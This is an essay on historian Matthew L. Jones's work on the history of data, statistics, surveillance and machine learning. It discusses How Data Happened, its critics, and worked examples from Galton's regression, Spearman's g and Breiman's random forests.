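# Matthew L. Jones on the history of data, statistics and the power of AI

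## Jones's work and his argument that data technologies could have been otherwise

Matthew L. Jones is a historian of science and technology at Princeton University. He studies how people who work with mathematics gained so much influence over how societies are run, from seventeenth-century philosophers with calculating machines to the builders of today's artificial intelligence. His best-known book, *How Data Happened* (2023), written with the data scientist Chris Wiggins, is a history of statistics, computing and machine learning since the late eighteenth century. Jones and Wiggins argue that the present uses of data resulted from particular decisions and could have been different.

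Jones began with the early modern period. *The Good Life in the Scientific Revolution* (2006) is about Descartes, Pascal, Leibniz and the cultivation of virtue. *Reckoning with Matter* (2016) follows calculating machines from Pascal to Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century. This early work is more closely related to machine learning than it looks. In a research statement for CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Jones describes a continuing interest in how people with mathematical methods claim expertise and gain authority. In *A History of Data from the Age of Reason* (2023), an interview with Jones and his co-author just before their book came out, he told Justin Hendrix that the older material shows a time when turning to mathematics was not the obvious choice, whereas administrators, business people and academics now do it by reflex.

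In the 2010s Jones took up data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in very large collections of records. In 2013 Edward Snowden released secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Jones thought the revelations needed a history, as Columbia Magazine's *A Secret History* reported, and he began one, titled *Great Exploitations*. He is now completing the book, which is about state surveillance of communications and information warfare, according to *Matthew Jones*, a profile by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

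*How Data Happened* grew out of a Columbia course called Data: Past, Present and Future, which Jones began teaching in 2017 with Wiggins, an applied mathematician at Columbia and chief data scientist at the *New York Times*. They taught it for seven years, according to *Matthew Jones Studies the History of Data, Surveillance, and AI*, a profile in Princeton's alumni magazine (Bordonaro, 2026). Jones moved to Princeton in 2023.

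The book has three parts. The first covers nineteenth-century attempts to apply the mathematics of astronomy to people, then turns to intelligence testing. The second begins with codebreaking in the Second World War, when the need to process intercepted messages drove the building of computers, and continues through Cold War intelligence, the privacy disputes of the 1970s and data science focused on prediction. The third covers ethics, the advertising and venture capital behind internet platforms, and the forces that might restrain them. Wiggins told Hendrix that in the first part data has power as an argument about what is true, while in the second data is the power itself. Ben Tarnoff, reviewing the book for *The Nation* in *How Everything Became Data* (2023), found its chapters, most of which correspond to lectures, poorly connected. He thought the book linked the history of statistics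 too loosely to the history of computing to explain how the two interacted.

### The argument from contingency

An outcome is contingent if it resulted from particular decisions and conditions and could have been different. Technological determinism is the opposing view that technology develops along a fixed path and society must adapt to it.

Jones told Bordonaro that societies build intellectual and technical systems, which become so imposing that people stop imagining alternatives. The historian's job is to recover the decisions and disputes behind these systems. Things could be otherwise, he told Hendrix, "and indeed were otherwise". In their book, Wiggins and Jones draw the political conclusion that people can change these arrangements because people made them. They write that undoing the harm of data-driven systems requires "concentrated political action", which in turn requires a clear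 understanding of how contingent the current state of affairs is.

Nobody can rerun the twentieth century, so most of the evidence that data technologies could have been otherwise has to come from cases where they "indeed were otherwise", or where people had a different arrangement within reach. Jones gives one example, about payment, in *The Ethics of Big Data* (2019), an episode of the podcast Future Hindsight. People now accept online services that depend on advertising and on watching what users do, yet engineers in the 1990s had developed technology that would have made cash transactions largely anonymous. This example is enough to reject the crudest determinism, since engineering alone did not decide the outcome. But it leaves open whether anonymous payment ever had a commercial chance against advertising, and if it had none, the example is rather weak evidence of contingency. The book's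 legislative example is better. Under pressure from business, Congress cut back the Privacy Act of 1974 until it covered only the federal government.

Even if data technologies could have developed differently, it doesn't directly follow that people can change them now. A choice that was open in 1974 may have closed since, as companies built on the result and grew rich enough to defend it. An outcome can also depend on things that no one controls, such as the date of a terrorist attack. Conversely, something that was inevitable may still be changeable, as when engineers dam a river that was bound to flood its valley. The history is useful, though, when somebody defends an arrangement by claiming that technology left no choice. A record of the choice is a good answer to that claim, and the defender has to find another reason.

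Wiggins and Jones argue that political action requires understanding that data technologies could have been otherwise, but they do not claim that this understanding is enough. Even calling it a requirement may be too strong. Tarnoff mentions truckers who take mallets to the electronic monitors their bosses have installed, presumably without having studied the history of computing. Still, the truckers had to see that the monitors were there because a boss had decided on them, which is a limited form of the same understanding.

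### The conditions behind ChatGPT

In his March 2023 interview with Hendrix, Jones applied the argument to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released a few months earlier. He asked what has to be in place for such a thing to come into being. He granted that the list of scientific and other conditions is long, then picked out three that have little to do with science.

One condition Jones named was a lax approach to privacy and to using whatever is available on the web. A language model learns from enormous quantities of text, much of it by people nobody asked for permission. Wiggins had pointed out earlier in the conversation that such a model might reproduce copyrighted text or text that identifies private individuals. Another condition was a business model that makes it plausible to spend as much as ChatGPT cost to build. Jones called this a distinctive part of US corporate law and development,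 not a truth of nature. He also named the vast amount of labour, largely underpaid and organised across the globe, that was needed alongside the "fancy" programmers. Without this combination, he said, the whole thing doesn't take off.

Jones's account is convincing if "the whole thing" means ChatGPT, a single product that one American company released at the end of 2022, but weaker if it means large language models in general. Stricter privacy law, or investors who wanted profits sooner, would probably have led to a different product or a later one. But Jones offered no comparison with a country that lacked one of the conditions, and once a first system is known to work, imitators may be able to do without something it needed. A determinist could accept all three conditions and still maintain that someone would have built a similar chatbot within a few years, and Jones's few sentences in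 an interview can hardly rule that out.

The example is more useful in practice because it divides the general idea that things could change into specific cases. A single legislature could change privacy law. On paper it could also change corporate law, but much of the economy depends on that law. No one government sets the terms of a global labour market. Jones said that none of the three is eternal, but a reformer learns little from that about where to start or what the attempt would require. He also observed that such conditions make possible things that people cherish as well as things they find deeply problematic, so anyone who removes one should expect to lose some of both.

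### Surveillance and the law

Jones makes the same argument in his work on the state. He disputes the common claim that new technology makes particular changes in surveillance law necessary to keep privacy and security in balance. "The internet and generative AI don't produce that law," he told Bordonaro in March 2026, and he plans to explore the gap between technical change and legal change in his next few books.

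Jones was making this argument by 2014. The abstract of *Great Exploitations*, a talk at Columbia, describes how the Bush administration combined several older developments after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to create a global surveillance regime, then sought to make that regime appear technologically determined. The best evidence for this is in Jones's slides for the talk (2014). In the late 1990s the Justice Department considered a scheme for contact chaining, which means starting from one telephone number or internet address and mapping who has been in touch with whom. The scheme would have used only metadata, the record that a communication took place without its content, and would have encrypted the identities of Americans. The department rejected it as a violation of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In a secret 2008 memo, although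 the amendment's wording had not changed, the department took the opposite position that contact chaining did not intercept communications and so was not a search under the amendment.

Before the September 11 attacks, the NSA was in a weak position. It had lost the "crypto wars", the fight over public access to strong encryption. Its budget was shrinking, its mathematicians were leaving, and Jones judged it unlikely to get the legal "modernization" it wanted. But in a report written earlier in 2001, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, predicted that politicians would quickly put the necessary legal regime in place after a sophisticated attack on the country's networks. Around 2000, the NSA's planners wrote that the Information Age would "cause us to rethink" the procedures and authorities of an earlier era, which presented a policy choice as something the era required.

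Judges also had a choice about scale. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to listen to a telephone call but not to collect the numbers dialled. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, later reasoned that if one person has no protected interest in such records, a great many people together have none either. Jones objects that this defence of the programmes ignores the effects of scale, even though scale made them valuable. "Volume is our friend" was the title of an agency email in the mid-2000s.

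This evidence is stronger than the ChatGPT example because it compares responses to much the same legal question before and after the attacks. It still isn't decisive, because the volume of communications grew hugely over those years, and a determinist can say that this growth would have worn down the Justice Department's resistance even without the attacks. Jones also noted that much of the record was still classified when he gave the talk.

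### Tarnoff's objection

Tarnoff accepts that people made choices and could have made others, which he calls undeniably true but only half the truth. People choose under constraints and incentives created by structures. These were industrial capitalism and colonial rule when statistics became a social science, and American imperial power and the postwar economy when data processing took off. In his view, an author who leaves these structures in the background avoids determinism but ends up with voluntarism, which treats history as a sequence of what people have willed. He worries that readers who believe the past was freely chosen will underestimate what it would take to choose again. He quotes the book's sentence "Militarism and capitalism didn't simply cause the shift to computer data processing" and replies that of course they didn't *simply* cause it, but they still need their full weight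 among the causes.

The charge of voluntarism seems wrong as a description of how Jones thinks. His account of ChatGPT includes no individual decision-maker. Seven months before the review came out, he named a legal regime, a form of corporate finance and a global labour market, all of which are structures. In his 2014 slides, he had already said that he wanted a structural account of earlier possibilities that became actual after 9/11. He also listed the kinds of explanation that he did not want to rely on alone, including one based on personalities such as Vice President Dick Cheney.

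Tarnoff was reviewing the book, however, and the interview does not fully answer the objection. In it, Jones names structures but does not explain why privacy law was lax or why the labour was so cheap. Tarnoff would presumably attribute both to capitalism and empire. If that is right, the three conditions have common causes rather than coinciding by accident, and a reformer who gets rid of one will face opposition from the interests that sustain the others.

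Capitalism is contingent too, as Tarnoff would agree, so the disagreement is about how much else has to change before the uses of data do. Wiggins and Jones recommend regulation, stronger antitrust enforcement, activism by tech workers and playing companies off against each other. Tarnoff thinks this is probably enough if the problem is a mismatch between new technology and existing values. If the problem is deeper, he wants a politics that changes the context in which people choose. Both sides accept the historical argument, so it can't settle the disagreement. The results of the smaller reforms might, depending on whether they last or companies find ways around them.

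### Generative AI and the humanities

Since the book appeared, Jones has talked about generative AI mainly as a teacher and to other humanists. He published a review article, *AI in History* (2023), in the *American Historical Review* that September, and in October he moderated a congressional briefing on the history of AI. In its handout for the briefing, the American Historical Association (2023) described AI as "rarely artificial and never intelligent" and existential threats from it as unfounded science fiction. The handout does not attribute these judgements to Jones, and he has been less dismissive in his own statements.

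Jones set out his position in March 2025, in a George Washington University talk announced as *Beyond Rejection, Beyond Adulation*. The announcement describes AI as full of bias, hallucinations and environmental costs. Its questions are what a critical use of such systems would look like and whether scholars can avoid both dangerous adoption and total rejection. That middle position fits the contingency argument well, since enthusiasts and rejecters can both treat AI as a finished thing to take or leave.

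GW Today's *A Delicate Balance* (2025) reported that at the talk Jones called the new AI "a valorization of all that is most interestingly human" and urged humanists to take advantage of it. People had always expected computers to be good with numbers, but ChatGPT caught the public imagination with stories and poems, which are the subject matter of the humanities. Jones also worried that the humanities would become attractive only when attached to something technical, typically prompt writing. He wanted educators to ask instead how technical practices could serve the liberal arts.

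The optimism is probably somewhat overstated. A machine that writes passable sonnets and legal briefs may raise the standing of such writing while lowering the pay of the people who do it, a threat to qualitative work that the announcement had named. The contingency of data technologies implies only that universities and employers will have some influence over which effect is stronger.

In October 2025 Jones led a session on latent spaces with the English professor Meredith Martin and the digital scholarship specialist Andrew Janco, in the *Modeling Culture Seminar* at Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities. A latent space is the internal numerical map on which a model places words or images, with similar items close together. Drawing on such work, Martin, who directs the centre, said in Princeton University's *AI and the humanities* (2026) that she sees no reason why humanists can't build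 better models themselves and help decide on their architecture and training data. Jones's argument would support her conclusion.

Jones and Martin also teach a course, Data and Culture, which ran for the second time in spring 2026. Students begin with the history of data and then consider what the growing importance of language models will mean. Jones told Bordonaro that the course treats generative AI as a question of labour, knowledge and practice. When he spoke of labour in 2023, he meant the underpaid workers on whom ChatGPT depended. The students also have to work out how the technology will fit into the jobs they are about to look for.

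## How statistics became a way to judge and rank people

In the first part of *How Data Happened*, Wiggins and Jones argue that statistics changed societies as well as describing them. When an official or a company sorts people by a number and then treats them accordingly, the treatment can change both their lives and the next set of numbers. Four people in the book illustrate how this happened: an astronomer, a eugenicist, a psychologist and an insurance statistician.

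### Quetelet's average man

Astronomers in the early nineteenth century could combine conflicting observations by averaging them. If ten people measure the position of the same star, they get ten slightly different answers. Small errors are more common than large ones, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the average is usually closer to the truth than a typical single measurement. Pierre-Simon Laplace and Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out the mathematics, including the bell-shaped normal curve that such errors tend to follow.

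The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied this method to people. European states were already collecting figures on their populations to raise taxes for war. Tarnoff recounts that Quetelet got these figures through officials he knew. He calculated averages for height, death and crime. Jones told Hendrix that Quetelet hoped to understand crime and suicide separately from individual choice. His generation had lived through the violence that followed the French Revolution, and he wanted a science that would let societies change gradually.

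In astronomy, each observation is a true value plus an error:

*observation = true position + error*

The star has a position whether or not anyone observes it. The heights of a thousand soldiers can be averaged in the same way as observations of a star, but the result is only their total height divided by a thousand. If a soldier is three inches taller than the average, the difference is not a measurement error. Quetelet nevertheless treated his averages "as if they were real quantities out there", a phrase Tarnoff quotes from the book. This mistake is called reification, which means treating a statistical summary, such as an average or a test score, as a real thing in the world.

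Quetelet also made the average man an ideal. Astronomers try to remove deviations because they are faults, and by analogy people far from the average looked faulty too. Wiggins and Jones write that the edges of the curve became "the realm of the pathological". Nothing in the mathematics justifies this. An army can use the average height to order uniforms without treating tall soldiers as defective.

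### Galton and regression

Francis Galton, a Victorian gentleman-scholar and cousin of Charles Darwin, was more interested in the ends of the curve. He thought Britain had too few people of outstanding talent and should breed more of them, and he coined the word "eugenics" for this programme. In Literary Hub's *From Eugenics to Targeted Advertising*, an extract from the book, Wiggins and Jones quote his fantasy of a state that would hold competitive examinations for young men and women, then pay towards the marriages most likely to produce eminent public servants.

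Heredity seemed to get in the way. Very tall parents have tall children, but on average the children are less tall than they are. Galton found that the relationship was linear:

*expected deviation of the child = coefficient × deviation of the parents*

Deviation here means distance from the population average. For height, Galton put the coefficient at about two thirds, after scaling up women's heights to make them comparable with men's. Suppose the population average is 68 inches and a couple's average is 71, a deviation of 3. Their child's expected deviation is two thirds of 3, or 2, so the child's expected height is 70 inches. A couple averaging 65 inches can expect a child of 66.

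Galton called this regression. It doesn't eventually make everyone the same height, because individual children scatter widely around the expected value and some average couples have very tall children. It also works backwards, since very tall people have parents who are, on average, shorter than they are. So regression cannot be a biological force pulling each generation towards the middle. It appears wherever two quantities are imperfectly related, as when the top students in one exam do rather less well in the next. Galton came to see that he could use the technique on data that had nothing to do with heredity.

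The method is valid, but it cannot support several claims that the eugenic programme depended on. The coefficient measures how closely children resemble their parents in height, but it does not separate inheritance from food, housing and everything else that families share. Galton also needed talent to follow the same pattern as height. His evidence in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) came largely from prominent families, which could pass on money and introductions as well as any natural ability. Even a complete theory of inheritance wouldn't settle whether a state should have a say in who marries whom. Wiggins told Hendrix that expressing a worldview in the latest technology of the day does not validate it.

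According to the Literary Hub extract, Galton's interest in breeding gave him the puzzle that regression solved. This is narrower and more convincing than the claim that early statistical methods "were developed to justify eugenics", which Publishers Weekly's review of *How Data Happened* attributes to Wiggins and Jones. That claim is too broad, since Laplace and Gauss were trying to locate stars and planets when they developed their methods.

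Galton's more lasting influence was probably on how institutions compare people. At an exhibition in 1884 he set up a laboratory that measured 9,337 visitors in 17 ways, from eyesight to strength of grip. With enough data, an examiner could describe a stranger by their place in the distribution, such as the top 5 per cent. Wiggins and Jones trace percentile scores in schools back to Galton, and see the same principle in online advertising, where companies pick out individuals by comparing them with everyone else.

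### Spearman's general intelligence

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. In 1904 he proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, lay behind all their results. In the simplest version of his model, each pupil has one value of *g*, and each test has a loading, a number for how strongly it depends on *g*:

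*score = loading × g + a part specific to that test*

If the scores are on a common scale and the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Take four tests with invented loadings, given in brackets:

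| | French (0.8) | Mathematics (0.7) | Music (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics (0.9) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| French (0.8) | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics (0.7) | | | 0.42 |

Four loadings reproduce six correlations, which is a real achievement because most sets of six numbers would not fit. Wiggins likewise conceded to Hendrix that the grades of many students lie roughly along one line. But Spearman treated the line as evidence of a mental energy in the brain. Wiggins calls this reification, and notes that the people found to have a lot of this energy were those who, like Spearman, had done well in classics.

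A different mechanism can produce the same table. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Classics uses 81 and French uses 64, so on average they share about 52. The correlation is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of 81 × 64, or 0.72. If mathematics uses 49 skills and music uses 36, the other five correlations also match the table. This mind has no general energy, and a high *g* just means having many of the skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made an argument of this kind against Spearman in 1916.

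The correlations therefore can't show which account is right. A score for *g* may still help to forecast next year's grades, since the forecast works under either account. The danger is that a school may treat the score as a measure of a fixed quantity of mental energy, which gives it a reason not to put much effort into pupils with low scores. Those pupils then learn less and score badly again, which seems to confirm the original judgement.

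### Hoffman, Du Bois and the price of life insurance

Frederick Hoffman, a German immigrant, joined the Prudential insurance company as a statistician in 1895. Wiggins and Jones use his work as an example of statistics helping to produce the facts it describes. Hoffman began with a real difference in mortality. Kelly Miller's *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1897) gives his figures for ten large American cities, which were 32.61 deaths a year per thousand Black residents and 20.12 per thousand white residents. Hoffman attributed the excess to race and explicitly rejected living conditions as the cause. He concluded that insurers should not offer Black customers equal terms. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a note for medical readers, reported that he still called doing so "the height of folly".

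In Tarnoff's account of the case, when a breadwinner died without insurance, the survivors fell into hardship that shortened their lives, so the next mortality table again included more Black deaths.

Prudential's discrimination against Black customers actually predated Hoffman's work. In 1881, fourteen years before hiring him, the company cut benefits for Black policyholders by a third while charging them the same premiums. This was equivalent to charging 50 per cent more for the same cover, and the American Academy of Actuaries describes the penalty both ways in its account of the period. Several states banned the practice. When New Jersey, Prudential's home state, did so in 1894, the company told its agents to stop seeking Black customers there, then commissioned Hoffman to show that it had good grounds. His statistics gave scientific authority to an existing policy, for which the company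 had already cited mortality figures in 1881.

The last part of the loop, from refused insurance to higher death rates, may also be weak. Prudential's policies for working people paid about $100, little more than the cost of a funeral, and many Black families found cover elsewhere. In a 1917 survey, 98 per cent of Black migrant families in Philadelphia held life policies. Refusing to insure Black people was unjust and must have hurt some families badly, but it probably had a small effect on death rates compared with the causes the American Academy of Actuaries lists, which are dangerous jobs, the worst housing and denial of proper medical care. Hoffman's explanation could have done more harm outside insurance, because anyone who believed that race caused the deaths had little reason to pay for drains or doctors.

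W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black sociologist, challenged Hoffman on statistical grounds in an 1897 review of *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. He described the statistical method as "the application of logic to counting", and thought Hoffman had counted without applying logic. Hoffman had predicted the extinction of Black Americans. He relied heavily on the 1890 census, in which their ten-year growth had dropped from 22 to 13.5 per cent. Du Bois replied that Hoffman would have to explain why race traits had been "held in abeyance for at least a century" and then taken effect in one decade. Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, quoted this remark and calculated that the white population, excluding immigrants, had grown by only 13.35 per cent in the same decade, so by Hoffman's reasoning it was in an even worse state.

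Du Bois's most important objection was that Hoffman had compared groups living in very different conditions. Suppose that poor people of either race die at a rate of 30 per thousand and better-off people at 15. If 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other are poor, their overall death rates are 28.5 and 19.5 per thousand, a gap of 9 even though race has no effect. In a 1906 study Du Bois argued that the racial difference would almost disappear if the population were divided by social and economic condition. Using data from 34 life insurers, he found that Black Americans had a better record than the Irish and one nearly as good as the Germans.

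Miller compared Black death rates in American cities with death rates in Hoffman's native Germany, such as 32.6 per thousand in Washington and 33.4 in Munich. He also noted that the Black death rate in the District of Columbia fell from 40.78 in 1876 to 29.54 in 1896, which is hard to explain by a fixed racial trait. Dare You Fight's *Death Rates*, a later article apparently by Du Bois, recommends comparing a group with its own past in this way. Some of Miller's evidence is weaker. He cited a lower death rate in Mississippi than in Massachusetts in 1880, but many Southern deaths probably went unrecorded.

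Insurers accepted immigrants at ordinary rates even though their mortality was similar to that of Black people. Du Bois's figures are therefore a good reply even to the argument that Black customers cost more to insure if they die sooner, whatever the reason. The companies could also have set prices by occupation or housing. By using race, they turned away Black professionals along with Black labourers.

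Jones told Hendrix that critics such as Du Bois objected to using science to justify existing arrangements, not to science itself. Colin Koopman's *From Galton's Pride to Du Bois's Pursuit* (2023) contrasts Galton and Du Bois for a related reason, to recover alternatives to the assumptions behind present uses of data. A better analysis of the mortality figures Hoffman used was in print within a year of his own, which is also good evidence that this history could have gone differently.

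### From mortality tables to policing software

Wiggins and Jones want to use these cases to explain something about present algorithms. The best support for this connection is feedback, and Tarnoff gives predictive policing as an example. Police software uses records of past crime to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Those records depend on what the law counts as a crime and where officers were looking. If a forecast sends more officers to a neighbourhood, they find more offences there, and the next forecast uses those new records.

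Suppose a hypothetical city has two districts with equal amounts of crime and 100 officers, each of whom records one offence a month. For historical reasons, 60 officers patrol the first district and 40 the second, so the records show 60 offences and 40. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to the records will keep the same split, so the imbalance never corrects itself, and the forecasts look accurate every month. If the police chief instead moves ten more officers each month to whichever district has more recorded crime, the split becomes 70 and 30, then 80 and 20.

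The effect should be strongest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover by patrolling, and weaker for burglary, which victims report. Tarnoff offers no measurements from a police force, so his example shows how the loop can work but not how large its effect is. A remedy close to the one Du Bois proposed for mortality is to divide recorded offences by the number of officers, which gives the same rate, one per officer, in both districts.

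Galton's belief in eugenics adds nothing to this argument. The software would have the same fault if an opponent of eugenics had invented regression, and researchers also use regression to look for racial discrimination in pay or lending. Du Bois and Hoffman both worked with death rates, but they chose different comparisons and were willing to draw different conclusions.

Institutions can, however, carry a practice forward. *Managing risk, managing race*, a dissertation on American actuarial science between 1881 and 1948, traces the explicit use of race from the formulas of insurers such as Prudential to risk assessments at parole hearings and the federal manual for insuring mortgages. This history connects to modern scoring systems much more directly than the biography of Galton does, since lenders and parole boards still use statistics to make the same kinds of decisions.

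Tarnoff complains that Wiggins and Jones's book connects the history of statistics too loosely to the history of computing. He wanted more about the continuities between racist statisticians such as Galton and the automated systems that now perpetuate racial hierarchies. Wiggins and Jones connect the two histories mainly through scale, arguing that codebreaking at Bletchley Park in the Second World War "made data analysis industrial". That helps to explain how organisations became able to score everybody, but not why some groups keep scoring badly. Tarnoff's own example of credit scoring explains more. When lenders replaced loan officers' judgement with computer models, decisions looked more objective, but the models could reproduce racial disadvantage and make it harder to see. His complaint is fair, though Galton is the wrong place to look for the connection. A historian would do better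 to follow a single variable, such as race or a neighbourhood that stands in for it, from a lender's paper files into its software.

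## How machine learning came to value prediction over explanation

Wiggins and Jones think data analysis became industrial at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers made educated guesses about the settings of German cipher machines and built machines to test many of these guesses quickly. The task grew during the Cold War. In 1955, according to figures Tarnoff quotes from the book, the NSA's more than 2,000 listening positions produced 37 tons of intercepted communications a month, along with 30 million words of teletype. No existing equipment could store or process so much, so the agency paid companies to develop new equipment.

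A codebreaker can check a guess at a machine's setting by seeing whether the message decrypts into German, without a theory of why the operator chose that setting. This is close to instrumentalism, which means judging a model by how well it predicts, whether or not it describes the process that produced the data. Ptolemy's astronomy, an old example, forecast the positions of the planets fairly well using circles that don't exist.

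Jones traced how this instrumentalist attitude spread through statistics and machine learning after the war in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (2018), an article he wrote alone five years before the book. In his account, instrumentalism developed at the edges of the established disciplines, often in research units funded by the military and intelligence agencies.

### Data analysis outside the statistics departments

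Applied statistics had been a great success in the war, but its American supporters used that success to build a mathematical, theoretical discipline. In 1962 John Tukey, a mathematician at Princeton and Bell Labs, called for a different approach, data analysis. He wanted it to seek "scope and usefulness rather than security", accept being wrong moderately often, and use mathematics as a basis for judgement rather than for proof. Tukey wanted analysts to discover things in their data, so he was hardly an instrumentalist. His manifesto matters to Jones's story mainly because it made mathematical rigour less essential to good statistics.

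The researchers who focused on prediction worked in pattern recognition. In the early 1960s, engineers at Philco, a division of Ford, were trying to recognise features in photographs automatically for the US Army. Others worked on the perceptron, an early neural network (a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells). By the late 1960s, according to Jones, most of these researchers cared little whether their networks resembled a brain. One of them, Laveen Kanal, wrote in 1968 that the field owed its successes to turning perception into classification. A classifier takes measurements and assigns a label, such as "tank" or "no tank". Anyone can score it by counting the wrong labels, without a theory of how people see.

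Vladimir Vapnik reached a similar position in the Soviet Union, at the Academy of Sciences' Institute for Control Science. The usual approach was to work out how the data arose and derive predictions from that. It failed when each record contained many variables. Twenty yes-or-no measurements, for example, have more than a million possible combinations, so a few thousand records leave almost all of them unobserved. Vapnik's group stopped trying to describe the whole process and looked only for a function that fitted the data. In 2006 he called the older approach realist and his own instrumentalist, but the philosophy may have been less clear to him in the 1960s. In the 1990s he moved to Bell Labs, where he and others developed support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side.

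Statisticians elsewhere were also rebelling against mathematical statistics, which Hayashi Chikio in Japan described as "good-for-nothing and not understandable". This is slightly awkward for Jones's belief that data technologies could have been otherwise, because a determinist can argue that computers and large data sets led researchers in several very different countries to make the same change. But in France, Jean-Paul Benzécri founded a school that used computers to explore and describe data and had much less interest in prediction. So the computer seems to have made the older statistics look inadequate without determining what would replace it.

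In the United States, business helped push machine learning toward prediction. Companies had been accumulating customer records since the airline reservation systems of the 1960s, and in 1998 the researcher Usama Fayyad compared a large data store to a "write-only, data tomb". Data mining applied the tools of pattern recognition to these records. A company can profit from correctly predicting which customers will respond to an advertisement without knowing why they respond.

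### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman gave this division its best-known description. He had left academic probability theory and spent thirteen years as a consultant, predicting things like ozone levels in Los Angeles and the class of a ship from its radar returns. He then joined the statistics department at Berkeley, where he was dismayed to find that every article began by assuming a model.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data-modelling culture assume that a particular kind of process generated the data, then estimate its parameters. Those in the algorithmic-modelling culture treat the process as unknown and look for the function that predicts best. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in the data-modelling culture.

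Breiman tried both approaches on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Each record contained 19 variables. His data model was logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of death, *p*, follows a formula:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₉x₁₉*

Each *x* is one of the patient's measurements, and each *b* is a coefficient estimated from the data. A doctor can read the coefficients to see which measurements matter. Breiman's algorithmic model was a random forest, which assumes no such formula. He tested both models by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the patients and predicting their outcomes.

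| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 alone | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 alone | 14.3% |

The regression coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 were important. But a regression on those two alone did worse than assuming that everybody would live, so the readable model was misleading. The forest identified variables 12 and 17 as important. They carried much the same information, and either predicted well without the other.

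The forest classified about eight more of the 155 patients correctly than the full regression did. Some of that advantage has little to do with the two cultures, because the regression had too many coefficients to estimate from too few people. Logistic regression did better with variable 12 alone than with all 19 variables. A more careful data modeller could have narrowed the gap.

Breiman was also less of an instrumentalist than his place in Jones's history suggests. He wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," and he meant information about how nature connects the variables. He thought a model that predicted badly was unlikely to be right about nature, so he used prediction as a test of knowledge. Vapnik was more radical, because he was content with a function that predicted well.

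### From one tree to a forest

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. To grow one, a computer tries many questions on the training data, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. For a new case, the computer follows the answers down the tree to the prediction at the end of the branch. In one of Breiman's consulting projects, a tree grown from 1,500 possible questions about a compound's mass spectrum predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the compound contained chlorine.

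Decision trees are easy to read. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials. One question in the tree was whether the case came from District N. On his way out he heard a judge say that the people there had been dragging their feet. The tree did not establish that, since District N may have had harder cases. Trees are also unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the data could produce quite a different tree, and so a different explanation, with almost the same error rate.

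A random forest uses this instability. The computer draws a random sample of the training cases and grows a tree on it, but at each question it may consider only a few randomly chosen variables. It does this perhaps a hundred times, then combines the trees' predictions by vote. A predictor that combines many models is called an ensemble.

The benefit is easiest to calculate when trees predict a number and the forest takes the average. Let σ² be the variance of one tree's prediction, meaning how much the prediction would vary if the tree grew from different samples. Let ρ be the correlation between any two trees, and *B* the number of trees. To find the variance of the average, add up the covariances of all *B*² pairs of trees and divide by *B*². Each of the *B* pairings of a tree with itself contributes σ², and each of the other *B*(*B* − 1) contributes ρσ². The result simplifies to:

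*variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B*

If one tree has a variance of 100 and the correlation between trees is 0.6, averaging a hundred trees reduces the variance to 60 + 40/100, or 60.4. A thousand trees reduce it only to 60.04. But if the correlation falls to 0.2, a hundred trees reduce it to 20.8. This is why the algorithm withholds most of the variables from each tree at each question, which makes the trees less alike. Withholding too many makes each tree predict badly, and averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the trees share.

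In Breiman's comparisons, a single tree had an error rate of 12.4 per cent in recognising letters, and a random forest had one of 3.4 per cent. The improvement was much smaller for diabetes, from 25.3 per cent to 24.2. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

The forest gets both its good grade for prediction and its poor grade for interpretability because its trees disagree. Combining different trees improves the prediction, but no single tree represents the whole forest. If all the trees agreed, a doctor could read any one of them, but the others would add nothing.

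Jones returned to this change in a 2023 chapter, *Decision Trees, Random Forests, and the Genealogy of the Black Box*. Decision trees became popular in the late 1980s as a model of interpretable algorithms, but by the late 1990s they were being used to build opaque ones. He argues that historians need to explain why practitioners gave up interpretability for better prediction, rather than assume that anyone would. His 2018 article had described random forests as among the most predictive and apparently most widely used machine-learning algorithms. That description is now dated, and by 2023 he was already writing of the "current triumph of neural networks".

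### Did ensembles prepare the way for neural networks?

Near the end of the 2018 article, Jones writes that a generation earlier people had found neural networks deeply problematic because nobody could see how they reached their answers. Businesses, intelligence agencies and scientists then adopted ensembles, which combine many models. His most famous example is the ensemble that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, in 2009. Once these users had accepted one kind of opaque model for its accuracy, they had less reason to reject another. Jones therefore concludes that the revival of neural networks from around 2012 "rests squarely on the legitimation of such ensemble models".

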